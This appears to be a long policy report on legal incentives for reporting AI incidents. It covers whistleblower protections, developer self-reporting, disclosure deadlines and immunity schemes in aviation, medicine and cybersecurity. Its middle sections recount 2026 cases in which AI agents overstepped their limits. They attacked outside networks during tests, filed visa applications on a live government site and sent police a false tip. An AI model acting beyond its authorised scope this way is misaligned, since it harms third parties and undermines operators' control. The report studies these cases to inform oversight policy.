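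The law doesn't stop a prosecutor from charging her or a victim from suing her. Because she volunteered her account, the privilege against self-incrimination doesn't keep it out of court. Such an account could be valuable to the plaintiffs in the civil claims over Tumbler Ridge. The claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting depends on what its staff actually knew, and Sharma points out that the province has so far pleaded that knowledge only on belief. A manager who described the meeting at which OpenAI decided not to call the police might supply the missing proof, including proof against herself.

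The European directive goes a little further. A whistleblower who follows its rules is not liable for the disclosure, even if she breaks a confidentiality agreement. Nor is she liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. If she copied a test report she was entitled to read, the directive would protect her. If she used a colleague's password to reach it, national criminal law would determine her liability. But the directive does not remove liability for conduct that was not necessary to reveal the breach. Switching off the filter was the breach, so the directive would give her no more protection for that act than she would have in San Francisco.

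The SEC's whistleblower program can pay people who took part in the wrongdoing they report. Someone whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC's rules offer no amnesty, so the agency can still bring a case against the whistleblower, though it takes her cooperation into account. A criminal conviction connected with the case disqualifies her from an award.

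Participation also affects the size of the award. In an invented example, an employee helps to mislead investors, and her report leads to a $10 million penalty for the company and a $300,000 penalty for her. The SEC leaves out her own penalty when it calculates the award, so she would receive between $1 million and $3 million, probably toward the lower end because of her part in the scheme. If she had planned the deception and the company's liability was based substantially on her actions, the SEC would leave out the $10 million as well, and she would receive nothing.

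In the decision rule, the program raises b but barely changes q. This helps a junior employee who played a small part much more than it helps the person who ran the scheme and knows most about it.

Bradley Birkenfeld's case shows that a whistleblower can receive a reward without receiving immunity, which is unlikely to reassure others who took part in what they could report. He was a banker at the Swiss bank UBS, and in 2007 he told American authorities how the bank helped rich clients evade tax. He asked for immunity, but the Justice Department refused. Prosecutors later said he had concealed his own dealings with a wealthy client. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to 40 months in prison. In 2012, after his release, the tax authorities paid him $104 million under their own award program.

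In April 2024 the Justice Department began a pilot program under which people who disclose certain corporate crimes they took part in can receive an agreement not to prosecute. They must be the first to come forward with new information, cooperate fully and give up their profits. Chief executives, finance chiefs and the organizers of a scheme do not qualify. The program concerns offenses such as bribery and financial fraud, so it would cover an engineer who concealed a safety failure only if her case also involved one of them. Antitrust authorities have long offered similar agreements to members of price-fixing cartels.

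Without such a program, the engineer's lawyer would have to negotiate for her. Prosecutors often let a person tell her story under a written agreement not to quote it against her at trial. These agreements usually let them use leads from her statements against her, which use immunity would forbid. The lawyer can at least describe the case without naming the engineer while finding out what prosecutors will offer, and what the engineer tells the lawyer stays privileged.

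### Anonymous reports

Anonymity can protect someone whom none of these laws covers, since employers can't dismiss and prosecutors can't charge a person they can't identify. But anonymity is easily lost by anyone who appears in the company's records. The company can search its logs for a quoted prompt or check who opened an internal document. If an engineer describes a meeting that eight people attended, her employer can identify her by asking which of them was unhappy about the decision.

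Reporting anonymously may also weaken an employee's legal position, because to win a retaliation case she generally has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she was the source. The European directive protects people who report anonymously and are later identified, but it lets each country decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports.

The details that make a report credible often identify its author. The message "a filter was off" gives investigators little to check. If it also included the filter's name, the date and the person who gave the order, they could check it within an hour, but perhaps only three people could have written it. Investigators who can't ask the author questions may also be unable to tell an honest mistake from a grudge.

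As a hypothetical example, suppose a company can confirm 80% of named reports but only 40% of anonymous ones. A named channel that receives 30 reports would yield 24 confirmed problems. An anonymous channel would need 60 reports to match it, and staff would have twice as many to investigate. When anonymous reports are this much harder to confirm, anonymity must attract many more reporters to be worthwhile, unless the company can ask them follow-up questions.

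Technology can let investigators communicate with whistleblowers who remain anonymous. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures and to send the whistleblower monthly updates on the investigation. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool that lets insiders report breaches anonymously and answer further questions. To address credibility, the SEC requires anonymous whistleblowers to work through a lawyer, who checks their identity and keeps a statement they have signed under penalty of perjury. They must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays an award.

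The scammer with the bank customer's details can't expect an award that would pay for a lawyer, so his best option may be to leave his own conversation with the chatbot out of his report. He could write to the company from a new email address and say that the chatbot reveals customers' details when someone asks it for a sample message from a particular bank. Its engineers could then try that request without finding his account. But if the chatbot disclosed the details only once in several hundred attempts, the engineers would need his log to reproduce the leak, and he would have to decide whether to give it to them.

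## Developers who report what their own models did

A company that builds AI models already has the logs that a user afraid of incriminating himself would rather not share. When one of its models does damage, its engineers can trace what the model did and often why nobody stopped it. They can therefore write a more useful report than any outsider could, but that report would also hurt the company more in court.

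Hoefer points out that the details in a candid report that other developers need to avoid the same failure can also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. These details may include what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short.

Suppose a model under test breaks into a hospital supplier's network. To win a negligence case, the supplier has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. If the developer's report says that the test system lacked a network filter and that an engineer had asked for one in March, the supplier has most of its proof. Under US evidence rules, the supplier generally can't use the developer's later installation of the filter to prove negligence, but many courts would let it use the developer's own analysis of what went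 wrong. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination that would let them withhold such an analysis, which is one reason their lawyers discourage written findings.

A report can add to the developer's legal risk even when nobody was hurt, because it proves that the company knew about the flaw. In an invented example, a flaw has a 5% chance of causing $200 million of damage if the developer leaves it alone and 1% if the developer fixes it. Victims who sued would have a 30% chance of winning, or 50% with a report showing that the company knew.

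| What the developer does | Calculation | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% × 30% × $200 million | $3 million |
| Fixes the flaw quietly | 1% × 30% × $200 million | $0.6 million |
| Fixes the flaw and reports it | 1% × 50% × $200 million | $1 million |

The developer does best if it fixes the flaw without reporting it. Reporting adds $400,000 to its expected damages, while most of the benefit goes to competitors whose models have the same flaw. A report might help the company by showing a jury that it acted quickly, so reporting could cost it less than that.

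### Five incidents in 2026

AI companies faced this dilemma in practice in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, companies disclosed a series of other breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two further cases, and Hoefer describes two from Anthropic. Some dates are unclear from the published accounts.

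| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected | When the public learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face | July | Nearly a week later | By late July | By late July | A technical report, an outside investigation and an EU inquiry |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | By late August | By late August | A month after finding out | By late September | An apology from OpenAI |
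| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | During an outside laboratory's test | Unclear | Unclear | Nearly two months later | No reported penalty |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Unclear | By early October | Early October | A White House demand for immediate disclosure |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | Early October | Criticism from the police |

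The harm was limited. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials. The Australian portal publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model filed the visa applications on the State Department's live website during an exercise that was supposed to use a practice form. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. The false tip to police in Philadelphia concerned a homicide.

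Politicians reacted strongly anyway. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in early August that US lawmakers had called for a government-held "kill-switch" after the Hugging Face attack.

### What explains the delays

An incident can stay hidden because the developer hasn't noticed it, has noticed it but told nobody, or has told the victims but not the public. Legal fear can directly prolong only the period after detection. It can indirectly delay detection if a company monitors its models less so that it has less to report, but nobody has shown that any of these companies did so.

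Most of the delay in Philadelphia came from late detection. Anthropic took until late September to find a tip that its model had sent in July, then told the police within about two weeks. The police criticized the whole delay, which they put at roughly two months. How much of it was deliberate made no difference to the people handling the tip, but it matters for policy, because a promise of legal protection can't speed up a report on something the company doesn't know about.

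The visa applications fit the same explanation. The model filed some in May and more in August, and Anthropic would presumably have prevented the second batch if it had noticed the first. Anthropic reported the applications to the government itself. It was also about to offer its shares to the public, and filed the offering documents in late October. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of those documents, so fear of lawsuits can encourage disclosure as well as discourage it.

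OpenAI took nearly a week to learn that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. It then published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. A company worried mainly about what its report might prove would be unlikely to invite outsiders to write a second one. According to a headline in The Express Tribune, OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack, so better monitoring might have helped much earlier.

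In Australia, OpenAI knew and still waited a month to send a warning. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI conceded in its apology that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. This is the clearest case of an unfinished investigation causing delay, but it doesn't rule out legal fear. A cautious lawyer would also tell a company to say nothing until it had settled the facts, and the delay would look the same to outsiders. OpenAI then sent its warning to a general public inbox, which suggests that it had no contact in the Australian government for this purpose, an obstacle that a legal promise would not remove.

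Google's silence is harder to explain. An outside laboratory was running the test in which Gemini broke into the three companies, and Google told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Legal fear, embarrassment and a belief that the laboratory should make the announcement are all plausible reasons. If Google or the laboratory warned the three companies promptly, the delay in telling the public did much less harm than it appears to have done.

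None of the five cases contains direct evidence that a developer kept quiet for fear of liability, but the table would not include a company that was too frightened to report an incident nobody else had noticed. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part secret. In the earlier decision rule, p, the chance of punishment despite silence, was high, and reporting added little to it. Fear should discourage reporting more when only the developer's own staff saw the failure.

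### Reporting duties and their thresholds

No US federal law clearly required any of these reports, so the duties came mainly from the states and the European Union.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier AI developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
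| New York's RAISE Act, from the start of 2027 | Frontier AI developers | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier AI developers | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

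SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, the threshold for which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

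The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. It might fall under the rule on deception, but showing that would require evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this made a catastrophe more likely. California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The other four cases look even less likely to qualify. A false homicide tip could have led to a dangerous arrest, but SB 53 doesn't apply to injuries that could have happened but didn't. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard that the three states share.

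If the state laws had covered the Australian breach, OpenAI's one-month wait would have missed both the 15-day and the 72-hour deadlines. Anthropic would probably have met California's deadline for the police tip, although the police had held false information for more than two months. When a deadline starts at discovery, a company that monitors badly can find an incident late and still report it on time. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act has the same weakness.

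In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, after they go on sale, so it would not normally cover a model being tested in a laboratory. The article also lets a provider file an incomplete first report and finish it later. This rule is useful for companies in OpenAI's position in Australia, because it means a developer can't cite an unfinished investigation as a reason for saying nothing.

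Supporters of SB 53 see its reports as evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. It also says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 did not clearly require any of the most informative accounts made public so far this year.

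### The EU inquiry into OpenAI's report

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. It killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, and the damage to property may have been too small to make it a serious incident. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding.

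Under a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025, developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of becoming aware of them. This points toward a duty to report, but OpenAI could still argue that the code describes good practice and can't widen the definition in the Act.

Other developers could draw opposite lessons from the inquiry. If OpenAI had no duty to report, it was investigated after volunteering information, so a company unsure whether it must report an incident might say nothing next time. If the office objected only to how little OpenAI told it, a fuller report would have been safer. Companies will probably report more thoroughly if the inquiry ends with a request for the missing details, and less so if it ends with a large fine based on what OpenAI volunteered. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose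 models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

OpenAI can withhold little during the inquiry, because a company's limited right to silence in EU law generally doesn't cover facts and documents, which are most of what a regulator needs in a case like this. The reporting rules also leave much of the investigation to the developer. GovAI points out that the rules don't require an independent investigation or regular sharing of lessons with other companies.

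### Why anti-hacking law hardly reaches the developer

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A June 2026 executive order directed the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the Act against people who illegally use AI to access or damage computers, according to HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order*. A developer whose agent attacks someone on its own initiative doesn't fit that description well.

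The Act's main offense requires intentional access without authorization. American law generally treats the intent of employees acting within their jobs as the company's intent, so prosecutors would have to find an employee who meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff were running an internal cybersecurity test and intended the agents to attack computers they were allowed to attack, but the agents went elsewhere. Prosecutors can't charge a model because it is not a legal person, and Fischer and Presta conclude that nobody is clearly responsible.

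Carelessness alone doesn't violate the Act, which punishes people who recklessly cause damage only if they first gained access intentionally and without permission. Victims who sue under the Act must also prove that someone violated it, so they would do better to claim negligence. Proving intent would be a problem in the Anthropic cases too. Someone who knowingly filed false visa applications or invented a homicide tip could face charges, but nobody at Anthropic appears to have intended either.

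A second incident could increase the criminal risk. Suppose a developer learned that its agents had attacked real companies during a test, then repeated the test without changing anything. A prosecutor could argue that the staff knew what would happen, and the developer's report on the first attack would be the best evidence. A candid first report therefore carries little criminal risk for a company that repairs the fault before it tests again. The report could be very damaging to a company that doesn't, but there seems to be little reason for the law to protect such a company.

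Civil liability is a more realistic worry. In mid-October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the Trump administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety and predicted conflicts over who would pay. For example, Google, the outside laboratory and the companies whose defenses failed could blame one another for the Gemini attacks. Each would want to see the others' reports before writing its own.

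### The White House demands immediate reports

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, at the end of September 2026. He also signed an accord with AI executives that committed their companies to safety controls and outside audits. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding."

Anthropic's disclosures gave the task force its first case. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force's leaders told AI companies they must disclose incidents immediately and that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility." The leaders did not specify the consequences. Their warning came just after Anthropic had voluntarily reported its own models' behavior, so Anthropic was the first company to face it.

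Gold (2026) first reported, in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior defense official and vice chair of the task force, took charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to Stan, the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so the demand for immediate disclosure was not backed by a statute.

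On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary guidance that is much more precise than the demand. Hoefer summarizes its two main definitions:

- **Control incident.** An AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the controls its operator had set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
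- **Control near miss.** An event does not become a control incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Hoefer notes that the visa applications look very much like a control incident, and the same reasoning would probably apply to the Hugging Face attack. The voluntary guidance therefore covers events that fall below the thresholds of the binding state laws.

Actions that an attacker directs, for example through prompt injection, do not count as control incidents, but jailbreaks fall within Michael's planned reporting system. An independent tester's findings could therefore reach the federal government, as they could under the AI Incident Reporting Act, and no published rule specifies whether her name would be included.

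Under the guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. They should also strengthen their controls before restarting the system. A developer that did all of this would learn a great deal from its failures, but it would also assemble most of the evidence that a plaintiff's lawyer would request.

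### The November advice on liability

A month later, on November 12, the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers, in sectors such as banking and energy, could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, an administration spokesperson told Reuters. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave a fuller account, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes. It said the task force had urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also wanted fewer overlapping reporting requirements.

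JRJ, a Chinese financial news site, carried an unnamed official's explanation that the old standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and could discourage the sharing of important information. The article presents the advice as a reversal of October's threats.

The accounts differ on whom the advice protects, so it is unclear whether the advice was a reversal. The think tank says it covers companies affected by AI-driven attacks, and the spokesperson spoke of infrastructure providers. Both descriptions fit Hugging Face better than OpenAI. The article on JRJ says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents, which would include a developer whose own agents carried out an attack. If the advice protects only victims, the October warning to developers still applies in full.

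Even on the generous reading, the advice leaves out much of what a developer has to fear. It concerns federal regulators, so it would not stop a victim from suing, a state attorney general from enforcing state law or the EU's AI Office from continuing its inquiry. It includes no promise that prosecutors will hold back. It covers voluntary reports, so a report that SB 53 required might not qualify. It is limited to cybersecurity, which would probably exclude the false police tip and perhaps the visa applications. None of the accounts mention testers, users or employees.

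The 12-month limit could undo much of the remaining benefit. A federal agency usually has five years to seek a civil penalty. If an agency only paused enforcement for a year, it could use a report from December 2026 against the company that filed it in 2028. Companies would need a promise that reports made during the 12 months stay protected afterward.

The agencies had only received advice. EconoTimes stressed after the meeting that the task force had discussed approaches but adopted no rule and created no new legal protection. An existing protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire on December 11, 2026. It shields companies from some lawsuits over monitoring their networks and sharing information about threats, but it was not written to protect a company whose own software was the threat.

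### GovAI's proposal for a safe harbor pilot

GovAI's brief recommends that governments pilot safe harbors to encourage early and candid reports. Most of its six other recommendations would place more duties on developers. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. They would also have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix failures, and governments would check that they did. Independent investigators would handle serious cases. Better ways to tell whose agent carried out an attack would help victims and regulators identify a developer that stayed silent.

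In the decision rule, the duties and better identification make staying silent riskier and more harmful to the developer, and the safe harbor makes reporting less harmful. Combining the two approaches is more promising than using either alone. A duty to report near misses would be very hard to enforce without some protection, because often only the developer's staff know that one occurred. A safe harbor alone would mostly benefit companies that already intended to report.

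*Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objects to a Senate proposal that would limit major technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them. The piece is not about GovAI's proposal, and its objection applies to a pilot only if the pilot blocks victims or state officials from acting. Both would remain free to act if one regulator promised not to use a company's report in its own penalty cases. But the company would then still face most of its legal risk, so a pilot modest enough to satisfy EPIC might not change much.

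Late detection explains the delay in at least two of the five incidents and probably three, but a safe harbor gives a company no reason to look harder for its own failures. If protection depended only on reporting soon after discovery, it might even reward a company for finding things late. A pilot could deal with this by protecting only companies that had kept proper logs and reviewed them regularly. The visa applications would be a good test of such a rule, because a regular review should have found the first batch before August.

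Independent investigation also conflicts with legal protection. If a company's report prompts an investigation, the investigators' findings are in a sense evidence derived from the report. Full use immunity would keep those findings out of any case against the company, and the victims could lose their best proof. If the findings stayed usable, the company would know that a candid report might lead investigators to evidence against it. A workable compromise would protect the wording of the report but leave the logs, and whatever investigators learned from them, open to everyone. The company would then lose little by being frank about its mistakes but would still be liable for the harm they caused.

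Near misses would be the easiest place to start. They have no victims, so protecting the reports would deny nobody compensation, at least until the same flaw hurt someone, and governments know least about them. A regulator could run the pilot for two years and have inspectors check a random sample of each company's logs. If they found 50 near misses and the company had reported 10 of them, its reporting rate would be 20%. Comparing that rate with the rate at similar companies outside the pilot would show whether protection had made a difference. The number of reports alone would not show this, because a company with better monitoring or more dangerous models would also file more.

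## What immunity achieved in aviation, medicine, cybersecurity and antitrust

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's safety newsletter *CALLBACK* (2026).

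An AI developer that fixes the cause of a near miss without reporting it leaves its competitors unwarned, as TWA was before its crash. Since the crash, aviation regulators have given up some of their power to punish in exchange for such warnings. Lawmakers have offered similar bargains to hospitals, hacked companies and price-fixers. The bargains differ mainly in whether they only keep a report from being used against the person who made it or also protect that person from punishment for the conduct reported.

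### How American pilots report their mistakes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, so pilots have reason not to report their own mistakes to it. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA collected reports of near collisions between aircraft. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), after about a year the FAA withdrew immunity for people who reported, and so few reported afterward that it ended the program.

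In 1975 the FAA tried again with a broader program and offered to waive penalties, but most aviation organizations opposed it because they distrusted the agency. A year later the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots, the organizations agreed to recommend the program to their members, and reports rose roughly tenfold. The FAA had already offered a waiver, so the change of recipient probably mattered at least as much as the immunity.

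The current rules appear in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles a report as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form describing what went wrong.
2. NASA checks the form for crimes and accidents. It sends crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The FAA receives both kinds, with the names still attached.
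3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip that carries the reporter's name and returns it to her as a receipt, keeping no copy. It can use the strip to contact her first if it needs more detail.
4. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA then shares the safety information.

A reporter gets two protections. First, the FAA may not use her report, or information derived from it, to punish her, which is close to use immunity. Second, if the FAA learns of her mistake in another way, such as from a radar recording, it may still record a violation but will not fine her or suspend her license. This second protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and did not reveal incompetence, she had no violation in the previous five years, and she proves that she sent her report within 10 days.

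The pilot keeps the receipt herself, so she can report anonymously and still prove that she reported if she needs to claim the waiver. Without anonymity, she might not be willing to report.

Until 1979 the waiver was broader, and a single report protected everyone involved in an incident, even people who had not filed one. FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond wanted to abolish the waiver, saying, "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing, and freedom from accountability is quite another." He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had been unable to take another 116 because of the waiver. At least one airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

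His critics thought he exaggerated the damage. Congressman John Burton found that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. The two sides compromised by limiting the waiver to people who filed reports themselves, and at first each person could use it only once.

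The system survived the narrowing of the waiver. ASRS received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s, and by 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month. Airlines forward most of these from their own reporting systems. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimated about 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which some 107,000 came through airlines. That leaves about 19,000 that people sent directly, roughly four times the annual figure from the late 1970s, though air travel also grew over those four decades and more.

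Air traffic controllers' share of reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, under a new non-punitive program for controllers, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit.

Some reports clearly led to safety fixes. One night a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and directed him over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. He landed safely and reported the incident. NASA had already received a similar report, so it warned the FAA, which changed the procedure. By 2026 NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts. It calls the number of accidents these alerts prevented "unknowable," which is fair because aircraft, training and warning equipment also improved greatly over the same fifty years.

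### Denmark before and after immunity

Denmark's experience shows how quickly people stop reporting when they lose trust in confidentiality. In 1997 a freedom-of-information request forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what people had told it. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by its director of quality and analysis. The penalties for mistakes had not changed, but outsiders were now more likely to read about them. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes the same sharp drop in other confidential systems after court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had reported.

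In 2001 the Danish parliament made flight safety reporting compulsory, made it an offense for officials to disclose reports, and gave people who reported within 72 hours immunity from prosecution and discipline. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists the exceptions, which include accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only by reporting it too, so neither can safely rely on the other's silence.

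The counts come from the Danish authorities and from GAIN Working Group E, part of an international aviation safety network.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All reports from air traffic controllers | 15 a year | 980 in the first year |
| Reports of aircraft flying too close together | 15 a year | 40 to 50 in the first year |
| Flight reports, mostly from pilots | Older voluntary system | Up more than 75% |

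The rise from 15 to 980 probably overstates the effect of immunity. Before the law, controllers seem to have reported only cases of aircraft flying too close together, and reports of those roughly tripled. Most of the other new reports concerned kinds of event that nobody had reported before. The increase of more than 75%, from Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), is a better guide because pilots already had a reporting system to compare with. But the same law made failing to report punishable, so even that figure can't isolate the effect of immunity. The fall in 1998 is better evidence of that effect, because nothing in Christensen's account suggests that the duty to report changed that year.

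Denmark also has some evidence about safety. The new reports showed that private pilots were entering runways without permission, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority ran a campaign in autumn 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, perhaps because the campaign taught pilots to notice them, and then fell every year to 9 in 2006. Total reports averaged about 3,700 a year, so the fall is unlikely to reflect a general loss of interest in reporting. This is one hazard in a small country, but the reports did lead the authority to act on a specific problem.

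The European Union adopted similar rules in Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. It bars governments from bringing proceedings over "unpremeditated or inadvertent" violations that they know about only because someone reported them, though national criminal law takes precedence. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that reports rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, faster than air traffic growth would predict.

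That rise happened even though legal protection remained patchy and feedback was poor. Only seven member states had any arrangement with their courts about using reports as evidence, and at one workshop 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what authorities did with reports. Companies told the Commission that the compulsory system still missed some events.

### Medicine

When a hospital investigates a mistake, it creates evidence that the patient could use in a malpractice suit. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets the hospital send its analysis to a patient safety organization, an outside body that studies errors from many hospitals. The patient's lawyers can't obtain that analysis or use it in court, and state licensing boards can't use it to discipline staff. A criminal court can use it only if a judge reads it in private and finds that it contains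 important evidence of a crime and that this evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

The Act protects what is said in a safety report, but it leaves ordinary records open and liability for the error almost unchanged. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose because two labels look alike. The patient can still get the chart showing the dose, and can still sue. He can't get the hospital's report to the patient safety organization explaining how the labels confused her, though his lawyer may question her about the mix-up.

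State courts have narrowed the Act's protection for records that hospitals had a separate duty to make. In 2014 Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to shield incident reports that state rules required, and in 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that patients could obtain records of harmful errors under the state constitution. The same conflict could easily arise over AI, because a developer might give the same account of an incident in a compulsory state report and a confidential federal one.

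There is little evidence that the Act increased reporting. The inspector general of the US health department, who audits its programs, reviewed the records of Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008, shortly before the Act's detailed rules took effect. Hospital staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed these patients, and in 61% of all the events they had not thought of the harm as something to report. That belief may have suited some of them, but training would probably have helped more than immunity.

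A 2019 report from the same office found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent further harm. But hospitals tend to think well of services they pay for, and the 80% figure does not come from comparing injury rates. After a decade, the evidence of the Act's effect on patients was still largely opinion.

Laws that protect apologies have had more discouraging results. Most US states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, in the hope that doctors will be franker and patients less angry. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi examined malpractice claims in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019) and found that these laws did not reduce doctors' liability, and that non-surgeons became more likely to be sued. A probable reason is that patients learn from an apology that something went wrong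 and can then look for other evidence. Use immunity would also bar that evidence, but apology laws generally protect only the apology itself.

### Cybersecurity

Three laws protect companies that tell others about cyberattacks. The protection covers only the report, so the company remains liable for any poor security the report reveals.

| Law | What companies report | Protection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
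| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical signs of an attack, voluntarily | Nobody may sue over the sharing, and regulators may not use the information against lawful activities | Companies must follow the Act's procedures and remove unrelated personal data |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 | Nobody may sue over the report or use it as evidence | Records not made solely for the report stay available to courts |
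| EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 | Serious incidents, with a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 | "The mere act of notification" must not increase liability | Fines for poor security remain |

The 2015 law has the longest record, and its results are disappointing. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of warning signs shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The legal protection did not change during those years, so it can't explain the fall. The inspector general blamed weak recruitment and the loss of a major contributor. The government's figures also leave out sharing through private groups, which the law protects too and which may have grown. Even so, protection from lawsuits does not by itself give companies a reason to take part.

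Congress let this law lapse on October 1, 2025, restored it about six weeks later, and has since extended it for short periods. Comparing how much companies shared before, during and after the lapse would roughly test whether the protection matters to them.

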